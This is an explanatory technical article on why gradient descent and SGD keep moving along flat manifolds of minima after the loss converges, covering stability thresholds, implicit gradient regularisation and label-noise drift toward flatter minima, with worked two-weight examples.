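# Why gradient descent with large learning rates drifts along flat directions of the loss instead of settling at a point

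## Step size, curvature and connected sets of minima

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights so that the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the training loss measures the remaining error. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction in which a small change would lower the loss fastest. The learning rate η, also called the step size, scales each move.

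The weights often keep moving after the loss has almost stopped falling. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) trained five standard image-recognition networks for ten more passes through the data after their performance had converged. The length of each step stayed roughly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found a similar pattern in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code trained at a constant learning rate. At positions where Python's grammar determines what comes next, the loss reached its floor within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons responding most strongly to each grammatical construct was still changing at the last checkpoint, two trillion tokens (word fragments) into training. However,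 the model's loss on its whole corpus was still falling, so some of that change may come from learning elsewhere.

Researchers have proposed several causes for why the weights keep moving and why the learning rate affects this motion. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, trace the motion to random error in the gradient. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, trace it to steps that bounce between the walls of a valley in the loss, with no randomness. A penalty on large weights or a slight slope in the valley floor can also move the weights. These causes can act together. Wilam lists five candidates for the code model and writes that they "need not exclude one another".

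### The update rule and curvature

Write w for the list of all D weights and L(w) for the training loss. The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points uphill. Gradient descent therefore subtracts it:

w(next) = w − η∇L(w)

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from the whole training set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random subset of the data, which takes less computation. The estimate equals the full gradient on average but has a new random error at each step. Li and colleagues therefore write SGD as the full gradient plus a noise term with mean zero, both multiplied by the learning rate η.

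If we repeatedly halve the learning rate η and double the number of steps, the path of full-batch gradient descent approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow. This curve satisfies dw/dt = −∇L(w), where time t is η times the number of steps, and the loss never rises along it. Because the equation doesn't contain η, any effect of the learning rate on where training ends up is a departure from gradient flow.

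The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point, and the Hessian, the D-by-D matrix of second derivatives, describes how that slope changes as the weights move. The Hessian's eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Around a minimum, the loss rises steeply on both sides along a direction with a large eigenvalue, while a zero eigenvalue means there is no curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Li and colleagues instead use "sharpness" for the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues, but here it always means the largest eigenvalue.

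### The stability threshold

The simplest curved loss is a parabola in one weight, L(x) = Sx²/2. Its minimum lies at x = 0, its slope at x is Sx, and its curvature is S everywhere. One step of gradient descent gives

x(next) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

so every step multiplies x by the same factor, and after t steps x has become (1 − ηS)ᵗ times its starting value. If the factor lies between −1 and 1, x shrinks to zero. That happens when S is below 2/η. If S is above 2/η the factor is less than −1, and each step carries x to the other side of the minimum and further out than before. The value 2/η is the stability threshold. For η = 0.1 it equals 20:

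| Curvature S | Factor 1 − ηS | First three positions from x = 1 | Distance from the minimum after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0.001 |
| 20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | 57.7 |

Overshooting is harmless in itself. At S = 15 every step overshoots, yet lands at half the previous distance. (Below S = 10 there is no overshoot, and x approaches zero from one side.)

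Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that with many weights, the same calculation holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Their example is a bowl with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09 the two factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and both coordinates converge. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the shallow coordinate still converges but the steep one diverges. One steep direction is enough to destabilise the whole process, so stability depends on the largest eigenvalue, not the average. The threshold also depends on momentum, a common variant that carries over part of the previous step. With momentum at the usual setting of 0.9, the threshold rises to 3.8/η for Polyak momentum and falls to about 1.36/η for Nesterov momentum.

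When S = 0, the factor is exactly 1 at every learning rate, so the weight stays where it is. A valley with the same parabolic cross-section along its whole length therefore produces no drift under full-batch gradient descent, however large the steps. Drift requires noise, a cross-section that changes along the valley, or an extra force on the weights.

The loss of a real network is close to a parabola only in a small neighbourhood of any given point. Crossing the threshold there means that oscillation will begin, but does not determine how it will end. If curvature falls with distance from the minimum, as Ma and colleagues assume in their one-dimensional model, the oscillation can settle at a fixed size instead of growing forever.

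### Why exact fits form a manifold

*A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin, 2026) uses a toy network with two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by ab. The only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. The pair (1, 1) fits the example perfectly, as do (2, ½), (4, ¼) and every other pair on the hyperbola ab = 1, so the minima form a curve.

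We can extend this to larger networks by counting equations. Fitting one example exactly means satisfying one equation in the weights. In three-dimensional space, one equation generally leaves a surface and two leave a curve, because each equation removes one dimension. With D weights and n examples, the solutions generally have dimension D − n. This requires the equations to be independent at every solution, which means that for each of the n outputs, some small change to the weights must alter that output and, to first order, leave the others unchanged. Equivalently, the matrix of the outputs' gradients must have full rank. Where this condition holds, the solutions form a manifold, a smooth set that looks like flat space from close up.

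*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that when a smooth network has more weights (D) than training examples (n), its zero-loss minima generically form a manifold of dimension D − n. When they don't, an arbitrarily small change to the training targets is enough to make them do so. The Hessian at such a minimum has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zero eigenvalues. If each example has b outputs, the dimension becomes D − bn (*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, 2020). For example, a network with 11 million weights that exactly fits 50,000 images, with ten outputs for each, would satisfy 500,000 equations, and its minima would form a manifold of 10.5 million dimensions.

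The theorem does not establish that an exact fit exists. Cooper constructs one for networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, and much narrower networks probably suffice. The dimension count also does not guarantee that the set of minima is connected. The hyperbola has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and no path of zero loss joins them. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that adding one neuron to each layer can join equivalent, isolated minima into one connected set. Drift takes place within a single connected piece, whether or not the whole set is connected.

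Smoothness also has exceptions. If the target in the toy example is 0 instead of 1, the solutions form the two axes, which cross at the origin, so the set is not a smooth curve there. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves that such singular points are absent for almost every dataset, provided the network is smooth enough. Many networks use ReLU, a unit whose response has a kink, and for them the smooth description holds only between the kinks.

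A more serious reservation is that a language model given fresh text cannot fit it exactly, because the same stretch of text can continue in several ways. In Wilam's tests the loss after the words "for x" was between 0.55 and 0.59 nats, a unit of prediction error. Predictions based only on how often each continuation occurs would give a loss of 0.571. Caporali and colleagues also note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, may not reach its lowest value at any finite setting of the weights. The manifold of minima is then an idealisation, and one can measure only directions of very small curvature.

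Flat directions are plentiful. In a small GPT-style language model, *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports a largest eigenvalue of about 217 and most of the others near zero. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved networks' weights along such directions. They measured curvature in a loss that compares a network's outputs with those of the original trained network, stepped in directions where that curvature was tiny, and corrected any change in the outputs as they went. An image network with 22 million weights lost less than 1% of its accuracy, while its internal representations changed drastically. The share of flat directions rose with the width of the network and fell with the number of image classes, as the dimension count would suggest. The cut-off for treating a direction as flat ranged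 from a thousandth to a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue, depending on the experiment.

### Across the valley and along it

At any point on the manifold, weight space splits into directions across it and directions along it. On the hyperbola, the loss at the point (a, b) has curvature a² + b² in the direction across and zero curvature in the direction along. The gradient pulls the weights back after a small displacement across the manifold, which raises the loss, but not after a small displacement along it, which leaves the loss unchanged. Musat shows that as the weights approach the manifold, the gradient turns perpendicular to it, and the cosine of the gradient's angle with any direction along the manifold is at most a constant times the remaining distance.

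Random disturbances therefore cause jitter of limited size across the manifold but accumulate along it. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, showed that for SGD in a two-layer linear network, the motion along the manifold amounts to a random walk. In Pashakhanloo (2025), *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, the spread of that walk per step grows as η² if the noise has a component along the manifold. It grows as η³ if the noise acts only across the manifold, because the weights must then leave it before they can wander along it. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the spread per step to a quarter or an eighth. Keeping the same training time (learning rate times number of steps) then takes twice as many steps, so the total spread still falls to a half or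 a quarter.

Larger steps do not always carry a network further. When Kunin and colleagues raised the learning rate of a trained image network, individual steps grew, but successive steps cancelled one another more, and the distance from the start grew with a lower power of the number of steps. They measured movement in steep and flat directions together, so the result does not isolate drift in the flat ones.

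Some motion along the manifold does not depend on step size. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, acts even on gradient flow. Musat trains a model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on the single sum 1 + 1 = 2. The exact fits form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Training first reaches the line near (0, 2), then slides along it to about (1, 1), the point of smallest norm. The training loss barely changes during the slide, but the model's output for the inputs 3 and 1 goes from about 2 to about 4. The weights' final position on the manifold can therefore greatly affect results on new data, although researchers dispute whether flatter minima are better.

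### What counts as a large learning rate

Gradient descent is unstable at a minimum when the product of η and the sharpness exceeds 2, so no fixed number separates small learning rates from large ones. On the hyperbola, the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 16 at (4, ¼). For a learning rate of 0.4, the sharpness threshold is 5, so this rate is small at the first two points and large at the third, though all three give exactly the same network function.

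Real networks show the same dependence over a much wider range. By the parabola calculation, the small GPT-style model with a sharpness of 217 would become unstable at learning rates above 0.009. Caporali and colleagues measured a sharpness of 1,475 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, before fine-tuning it, which puts its limit at about 0.0014. Sharpness also changes during training. Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow on a VGG-type image network and found that sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, which lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.32 to 0.0009. A rate of 0.01 is about a thirtieth of the limit at the start of that path and eleven times the limit at the peak. Gradient descent at 0.01 would not follow the path that far, because sharpness tends to stop rising near 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability.

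The learning-rate threshold determines whether the weights bounce. Gradient noise still moves them at learning rates far below the threshold, but slowly. The analysis by Li and colleagues covers on the order of 1/η² steps, or about a million when η = 0.001.

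## The small-step account: gradient flow stops where it reaches the minima

The simplest account of where training ends treats gradient descent as gradient flow with small errors. Gradient flow follows one path from each starting point and stops when it reaches the manifold of minima, where the gradient is zero. In this account, the starting point alone determines which minimum the network reaches. The learning rate affects only the number of steps needed to get there, and the network does not drift afterward.

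This account works well while the sharpness stays below 2/η. If the curvature along a step never exceeds S, one step of full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηS/2)‖∇L‖², where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. The factor in parentheses is positive whenever S is below 2/η, so the loss falls at every step until the gradient reaches zero.

### How closely stable training follows the flow

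In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network at several learning rates on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They plotted sharpness against training time t instead of the number of steps. The curves coincided until each reached its own threshold 2/η, and the loss fell at every step up to that point. They also computed gradient flow directly with a Runge–Kutta method, which combines several gradient evaluations per step to follow a smooth curve accurately. For many networks, including three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, gradient descent stayed close to this path until the sharpness reached 2/η.

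The agreement is common, but it failed for a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), some networks with kinked activation functions such as ReLU, and a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply by matrices. The last exception is awkward for theorists, who often study gradient flow on deep linear networks.

Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, checked the agreement between gradient descent and gradient flow without computing the flow. They trained three-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits at η = 0.001, then repeated the runs with steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller. At matching times, the weights from different runs were much closer to one another than to their common starting point. If making the steps 20 times smaller barely changes the path, the original path was probably already close to gradient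 flow.

Training with stable steps can be very slow, however. For the VGG network mentioned earlier, Cohen and colleagues calculated that training at any stable learning rate would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, well outside the stable range, the same network finished training in 329 steps. The small-step account therefore describes the early part of many training runs, but it describes a whole run only if that run is impractically slow.

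### Why error bounds do not explain the agreement

Gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation in discrete steps, applied to gradient flow. Each step departs slightly from the smooth path of the flow, and the curvature of the loss determines how that error changes afterwards. Errors shrink where the loss curves upwards in every direction, because neighbouring paths converge there. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue −m, neighbouring paths can separate in proportion to e^(mt), where t is training time.

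Elkabetz and Cohen used this to derive a limit on the learning rate that keeps gradient descent within a chosen distance of the flow. If all curvatures are at least some positive number, one learning rate works for any length of training. If the lowest curvature is zero, the limit shrinks as 1/t, where t is the training time, and if it is negative, the limit shrinks exponentially with t. Neural networks are in the last case. If the lowest curvature were −1 throughout the VGG network's 14.91 units of training time, an early error could grow about three-million-fold.

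The resulting guarantees are far too cautious. For a three-layer linear network with one output, the paper's formula gives a maximum learning rate of about 2 × 10⁻²¹, even on the most favourable assumptions. The paper's networks trained on digits followed gradient flow at a learning rate of 0.001, though they had ten outputs and a different loss.

Part of the explanation is that when training starts from weights near zero, gradient flow keeps the layers at similar sizes, which limits how negative the lowest eigenvalue can become. This limit rises towards zero as the network approaches a perfect fit, but the bounds are still loose. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes the close fit between gradient descent and gradient flow as theoretically unexplained.

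### An example that can be solved exactly

The two-weight network from the previous section shows precisely what the small-step account gets right and where it fails. Call the weights x and y, so that the loss is (xy − 1)²/2 and the minima lie on the curve xy = 1. Two quantities describe the position:

r = xy − 1, the error in the network's output

D = x² − y², the imbalance between the two weights

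The slope of the loss is ry in the x direction and rx in the y direction. Under gradient flow, x² and y² therefore change at the same rate, −2rxy, and their difference D stays constant. The path follows a curve of fixed D toward xy = 1, approaching it ever more slowly. Each value of D corresponds to one point on each branch of minima, so the starting point determines which minimum the path approaches.

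A discrete step replaces x by x − ηry and y by y − ηrx. Squaring both and subtracting gives

D(next) = (1 − η²r²) D

The terms proportional to η cancel, as they do in gradient flow. What remains is an extra η²r²y² in x² and an extra η²r²x² in y². The smaller weight receives the larger addition, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Ginsburg (2020), in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, derived this identity and extended it to chains of more than two weights. (His loss lacks the factor ½, so his learning rate is half of η here.)

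Shrinking D means moving to flatter minima. Since (x² + y²)² = D² + 4x²y², the sharpness x² + y² equals √(D² + 4) on the curve.

The factor 1 − η²r² is below one whenever there is any error left, so every discrete step drifts a little towards balance. How far the weights get depends on how long the error lasts. If the steps are stable, r shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηS per step, where S is the sharpness of the nearby minimum. Adding up the reductions gives a total relative fall in D of about

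ηr₀² / (S(2 − ηS))

where r₀ is the initial error. For small η the fall is proportional to η, which is why gradient flow is the correct limit. As ηS approaches 2, the denominator approaches zero and the drift becomes large.

Take the start (1.8, 0.6), where r = 0.08 and D = 2.88. Gradient flow ends at about (1.79, 0.56), where the sharpness is 3.51. Running the update rule at three learning rates gives:

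| Learning rate η | Stability threshold 2/η | Total fall in D | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | none | 0 | 3.51 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.01% | 3.51 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.4% | 3.50 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | 16% | 3.15 |

Increasing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the end point almost where gradient flow puts it, but increasing it to 0.6 moves the end point a long way. At η = 0.6 the nearby minimum is sharper than the threshold, so the weights cannot settle there. The error alternates in sign and grows: 0.080, −0.090, 0.097, −0.109, 0.115, −0.129. Each jump across the curve reduces D slightly, and after five steps D has fallen to 2.83.

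The sharpness on the curve is below 3.33 only where D is below about 2.67. The weights get there at about the thirteenth step, when the error has levelled off at a magnitude of around 0.17. The oscillation then dies away, and the weights come to rest near (1.67, 0.60). The end point now depends on the learning rate as well as the starting point, because gradient descent at this learning rate can't settle at the minimum that gradient flow would have reached.

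Ginsburg points out that D need not reach zero, since the imbalance stops changing once the loss reaches zero. In this example, the drift ends soon after the weights reach a minimum flat enough to be stable. With larger steps, gradient descent on the same kind of loss can also oscillate forever or diverge.

### Balancing in matrix factorisation

The same effect appears when x and y are long vectors or matrices rather than single weights. Matrix factorisation, for example, means writing a given matrix as a product of two others. Multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged, so the minima again form connected sets, and the flattest ones have balanced factors.

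Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved that large steps balance the factors in some cases of this problem. In the simplest case, the target is a single positive number μ, and x and y are vectors whose inner product should equal it. Their theorem covers learning rates up to the smaller of 4/(‖x₀‖² + ‖y₀‖² + 4μ) and 1/(3μ), where x₀ and y₀ are the starting vectors. From almost every start, gradient descent then converges to a minimum with

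‖x‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ 2/η

The left-hand side is the sharpness at the minimum, so the inequality is the familiar stability condition. Given that the weights converge at all, it is what one would expect. The harder part of the proof is to show that they do converge when the learning rate is too large for the minimum next to the start. If that minimum is very unbalanced, its sharpness is close to ‖x₀‖² + ‖y₀‖², and the permitted rate is almost 4 divided by the sharpness, or twice the usual limit. The proof has two phases. In the first, ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² decreases at every step or every second step, which carries the weights away from the sharp region. In the second, they converge to a flatter minimum. (The run at η = 0.6 above lies outside the theorem, whose limit for that starting point is about 0.33.)

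The balancing can be much stronger than the theorem guarantees. In one experiment with μ = 1, the two vectors started with lengths 18 and 0.09, and the learning rate was about 0.0122. The theorem allows a final distance between x and y of up to 12.7, but the measured distance fell from 18.0 to 0.015.

Large steps do not always have this effect, which also depends on the shape of the loss away from the minima. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases*, compared losses that share the minima xy = 1 but behave differently elsewhere. When the loss changed very steeply away from the curve, gradient descent could converge without balancing the weights, even at a learning rate above the stability limit for the sharpest region it crossed. For such losses, they also found a stricter cap on the final sharpness, 1/η instead of 2/η. In their neural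 network experiments, the choice of loss and activation function also affected whether balancing appeared.

### A corrected gradient flow

Perhaps gradient flow only needs a small correction for the size of the steps. To find one, compare the two processes over a time η, starting from the same point with gradient g and Hessian H. Gradient flow moves the weights by −ηg + (η²/2)Hg, plus smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. Gradient descent moves them by −ηg. If we add −(η/2)Hg to the velocity of the flow, the two agree to second order in η. And because Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², the corrected flow is simply gradient flow on a different loss:

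L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this penalty on steep slopes and named its effect in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. The regularization is "implicit" because it arises from taking finite steps rather than from a term added to the training loss. With the correction, the mismatch after a single step falls from order η² to order η³.

In the two-weight example, the penalty makes D decay at the rate ηr²D, so over a time η it falls by a fraction of about η²r², which matches the exact identity. Barrett and Dherin tested essentially the same model, starting from (2.8, 3.5). At a moderate learning rate, gradient descent took a longer route than gradient flow and reached a different point on the curve of minima, with smaller weights. The corrected flow, which includes the penalty, followed that route more closely than the original flow did.

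But the corrected flow also stops at the minima. The penalty depends on the gradient, which is zero there, so it can change where the path meets the manifold but cannot move the weights after that. The corrected flow does not reproduce the bouncing either. From the start (1.8, 0.6) at η = 0.6, it goes directly to the nearby minimum and D falls by about 0.03%, compared with 16% for gradient descent.

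Tests on real networks show the same pattern. Cohen, Damian and colleagues trained a convolutional image network at η = 0.01 and computed both gradient flow and the corrected flow alongside it. During stable training, the corrected flow was visibly closer to gradient descent, but gradient flow was already close enough that they left the penalty out of their own theory. After the sharpness reached 2/η, both flows moved steadily away from gradient descent's weights. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) had reported a similar separation from gradient flow, with the distance growing linearly in time, for two image networks and a small Transformer. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), equations that include the average effect of the oscillations stay more than ten times closer to gradient descent than a flow for stable training does. Most of gradient flow's error in these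 experiments therefore comes from oscillation beyond the threshold, rather than from small errors that build up during stable training.

In one result that seems to favour the penalty, Barrett and Dherin added it explicitly to the training loss of an image network, and test accuracy rose by more than 12%. Cohen, Damian and colleagues suggest that such gains could also arise because an explicit penalty lowers the stability threshold. On a parabola with curvature S, a penalty of (τ/4)‖∇L‖² changes the multiplier of each step from 1 − ηS to 1 − ηS − ητS²/2. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the steps become unstable at a sharpness of 78 instead of 200. In their experiment, the sharpness levelled off at about 78. The benefit may therefore come from oscillations controlling curvature more strongly, in which case it would be weak evidence about the corrected flow itself.

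Practical training uses SGD, and there the correction has an additional part. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, considered one pass through the training data, divided into m fixed batches. Averaged over all orders of the batches, the weights end close to the path of gradient flow on

L(w) + (η/4m) Σ‖∇Lₖ(w)‖²

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k and the sum runs over all m batches. The extra term penalises the squared gradient of the full loss, as before, and also the disagreement between batches. The derivation requires mη to be small, which is a demanding condition. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, m is 391, so even η = 0.001 gives mη = 0.39. It also describes only the average over batch orders and leaves out the scatter of individual runs.

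If the network fits every example exactly, all the batch gradients vanish and this flow stops at the minima too. If it cannot, the batch gradients differ at a minimum of the full loss, so the penalty may have a nonzero gradient there. Smith and colleagues note that such a point may not be a local minimum of the modified loss. Random error in the gradient can therefore keep the weights moving at learning rates far too small to make them bounce.

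## The noise account: Li, Wang and Arora (2021)

Li, Wang and Arora show that random error in the gradient can produce a steady drift along the manifold of minima, as well as random movement, even though the error averages to zero. They also give an equation for the drift. It is only of order η² per step, where η is the learning rate, but it accumulates because nothing undoes it along a flat direction. After about 1/η² steps, the weights have moved a distance that does not shrink with the learning rate.

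### How zero-mean noise produces a drift

The simplest case is label noise. At each step, the training procedure picks an example and adds a fresh random error of +δ or −δ, with equal probability, to its target. Even when the network fits every example exactly, its output differs from the noisy target by δ, so the gradient of the loss is nonzero. It equals ±δ times the gradient of the network's output on that example.

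This determines how strong the noise is in each direction. The loss here is half the squared error, averaged over examples. At an exact fit, the Hessian H is the average of each output gradient times its transpose. The covariance matrix of the noise is this average multiplied by δ², or cH with c = δ², so label noise is strong in steep directions and absent in flat ones.

Now consider a valley with one coordinate u across it and one coordinate v along it:

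L(u, v) = h(v)u²/2

The floor lies at u = 0, and h(v) is the curvature of the cross-section at position v. Across the valley, one step gives

u(next) = (1 − ηh)u + ηε

where ε has mean zero and variance ch. Curvature pulls u back towards the floor and noise pushes it away again. After roughly 1/(ηh) steps the two balance, and the variance V of u stops changing:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²ch, so V = ηc/(2 − ηh) ≈ ηc/2

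The curvature h drops out of the approximate answer because steeper walls pull harder but also come with stronger noise.

Along the valley, the slope of the loss is h′(v)u²/2. This is zero on the floor. On either side of the floor it has the same sign, because u is squared, so displacements to the left and right do not cancel. Replacing u² by its average, ηc/2, gives an average slope of ηch′(v)/4. Gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, so the weights move by

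−(η²c/4) h′(v)

per step, towards the part of the valley where the walls are less steep. With many steep directions the contributions add up, and the sum of the curvatures is the trace of the Hessian. The general drift per step is

−(η²c/4) ∇ᴛ tr H

where ∇ᴛ is the part of the gradient that points along the manifold.

The noise also causes some random wandering along the valley, but this is minor for label noise. The leading part of label noise acts only across the manifold, and Pashakhanloo found that in this case the spread of the random walk grows by order η³ per step. Over 1/η² steps the spread adds up to order η, which vanishes as the learning rate shrinks, while the drift over the same number of steps does not.

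### Label noise in the two-weight example

The loss (xy − 1)²/2 from the previous section allows an exact check. There, each step multiplied the imbalance D = x² − y² by 1 − η²r², where r = xy − 1 is the error. With label noise, the update uses the noisy error r − ξ, where ξ is +δ or −δ. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, points out that the identity still holds exactly at every step:

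D(next) = (1 − η²(r − ξ)²) D

Near the curve of minima, r is small, so D shrinks by a fraction of about η²δ² per step. The drift formula gives the same rate when applied to the trace x² + y². Because the noisy error does not go to zero, D keeps shrinking until the weights are balanced.

For δ = 0.5, the rate implies the following:

| Learning rate η | Stability threshold 2/η | Steps for D to halve | Training time (η × steps) |
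|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | about 280 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 200 | about 28,000 | 280 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | about 2.8 million | 2,800 |

Suppose the weights start on the curve with D = 2.88, where the sharpness is 3.51. Halving D once lowers the sharpness to 2.46, and halving D again lowers it to 2.13. As D keeps shrinking, the sharpness approaches 2, the lowest value on the curve. All three learning rates lead to the same point, and all three thresholds are far above the sharpness, so oscillations in the weights never grow. Noise-free gradient descent at η = 0.1, from the nearby start used earlier, reduced D by only 0.01% in total.

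(These are small-step figures. At η = 0.1 the jitter in r adds to the noisy error and speeds up the drift by between a tenth and a fifth.)

### From a local result to the whole path

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) discovered this effect in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is the motion of u above, a random walk with a pull towards the centre. They asked whether label noise drives a network away from a starting point very near an exact fit. If the trace of the Hessian has a slope along the manifold at that point, then after η^−1.6 steps the weights have moved at least a constant times η^0.4, and the trace has fallen by a similar amount. If it has no slope, the weights stay within η^0.44 of their starting point over the same number of steps.

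Ignoring constants, this means about 63,000 steps and a movement of 0.06 at η = 0.001. The guaranteed movement tends to zero as η does, so the theorem gives the direction in which the weights start to move but does not describe their path over any appreciable distance.

Their experiments went further than the proof. In one, they used SGD to reconstruct a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise, but the error on new measurements fell to zero only with label noise and stayed high otherwise. The number of steps this fall took was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, which matches a drift of order η² per step. In this problem, a low trace of the Hessian corresponds to a low sum of singular values, which favours matrices of low rank.

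Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the argument by joining many local analyses end to end. Each one starts where the last stopped, and along the way a regularised loss keeps falling. They proved that label-noise SGD eventually comes close to a stationary point of

L(w) + λR(w), with λ = ηδ²/B

where B is the number of examples per step. For small η, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero, so it need not be the flattest minimum, or even a local minimum of the regularised loss.

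They also tested whether label noise could move a real network away from a poor solution. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the training images perfectly, then continued with label noise that changed each label with probability 0.2. One starting point came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The other had only 48%, because the network had first memorised random labels and then learned the true ones. Training with label noise from the 76% starting point reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and training from the 48% starting point came within one percentage point of it. The trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose, and the effect was stronger at larger learning rates. Label noise can therefore move a network a long way from an exact fit, but the correlation does not establish that the fall in the trace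 caused the gain in accuracy.

Label flips also remove a difficulty with cross-entropy, whose lowest value may lie at infinitely large weights. For a two-class problem with 20% of labels flipped at random, the best output is ln 4, or about 1.39. A network can produce this output with finite weights, so a manifold of minima can exist.

### The limit theorem

Li and colleagues replaced the chain of local arguments with a single limit. Their main tool is a theorem that Katzenberger proved in 1991 about random processes with a strong pull towards a manifold. As the pull becomes infinitely fast compared with the noise, the process converges to a random motion on the manifold. To apply the theorem to SGD, they measure time in units of 1/η² steps. In these units, the pull of the gradient grows stronger as η shrinks, while the strength of the noise stays constant.

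To separate the slow motion along the manifold from the fast jitter across it, let Φ(w) be the minimum that gradient flow would reach from a point w near the manifold. Moving w along the flow doesn't change Φ(w), since the flow still ends at the same minimum. The gradient's large contribution therefore drops out of the equation for Φ, leaving only the effect of the noise.

In the two-weight example, gradient flow conserves D, so Φ sends each point to the minimum with the same D. Following Φ(w) therefore means following D and ignoring the error r. The drift is the second-order change in D caused by noisy steps across the curve. A step of size ηξ changes D by −η²ξ²D, regardless of the sign of ξ.

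Katzenberger's theorem expresses the limiting motion through the derivatives of Φ, which one can rarely write down. Li and colleagues calculated those derivatives on the manifold from the derivatives of the loss. The resulting equation allows noise of any covariance and has four parts:

- **Tangent noise.** The component of the noise along the manifold survives as a random walk.
- **Compensation.** A random step along a straight tangent would leave a curved manifold, so a correction keeps the motion on it. This depends only on the shape of the manifold.
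- **Normal regularisation.** Noise across the manifold produces the drift derived above.
- **Mixed regularisation.** Correlation between the noise along and across the manifold produces a further drift.

For label noise, everything except the normal term drops out. The limiting motion is no longer random and follows

dY/dt = −(c/4) ∇ᴛ tr H(Y)

where Y is the position on the manifold and t is η² times the number of steps.

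The second case is isotropic noise, which has equal strength in every direction. The weights then also move randomly along the manifold. If the noise across the valley has variance s instead of ch, the jitter has variance of about ηs/(2h), and the drift becomes −(η²/4)(s/h)h′. For constant s, this drift lowers the logarithm of h, so with several steep directions it lowers the sum of the logarithms of the positive curvatures. Reducing a curvature from 100 to 50 then counts the same as reducing another from 2 to 1, whereas under label noise the first reduction counts fifty times as much.

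The theorem requires that the loss is smooth, that the number of steep directions is constant along the manifold, and that the limiting motion stays in the region where gradient flow leads back to the manifold. It replaces the accumulated noise with Brownian motion, the continuous form of a random walk. This is reasonable for label noise of fixed size, but the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that SGD noise often violates the central limit theorem, on which such approximations rest.

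### The theorem does not require large steps

The theorem concerns learning rates that tend to zero, over a number of steps that grows as 1/η², so it does not explain what happens at large learning rates. The drift does not require a large learning rate, though a larger one speeds it up. In the label-noise limit, the learning rate affects how many steps the drift takes, but not its path along the manifold or its end point.

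Li and colleagues deliberately chose small learning rates, citing experiments in which these led to equally good networks after longer training. Larger noise might also move the weights from one valley to another, but at small η this would take a number of steps exponential in 1/η. Their mechanism works within a single valley and needs far fewer steps.

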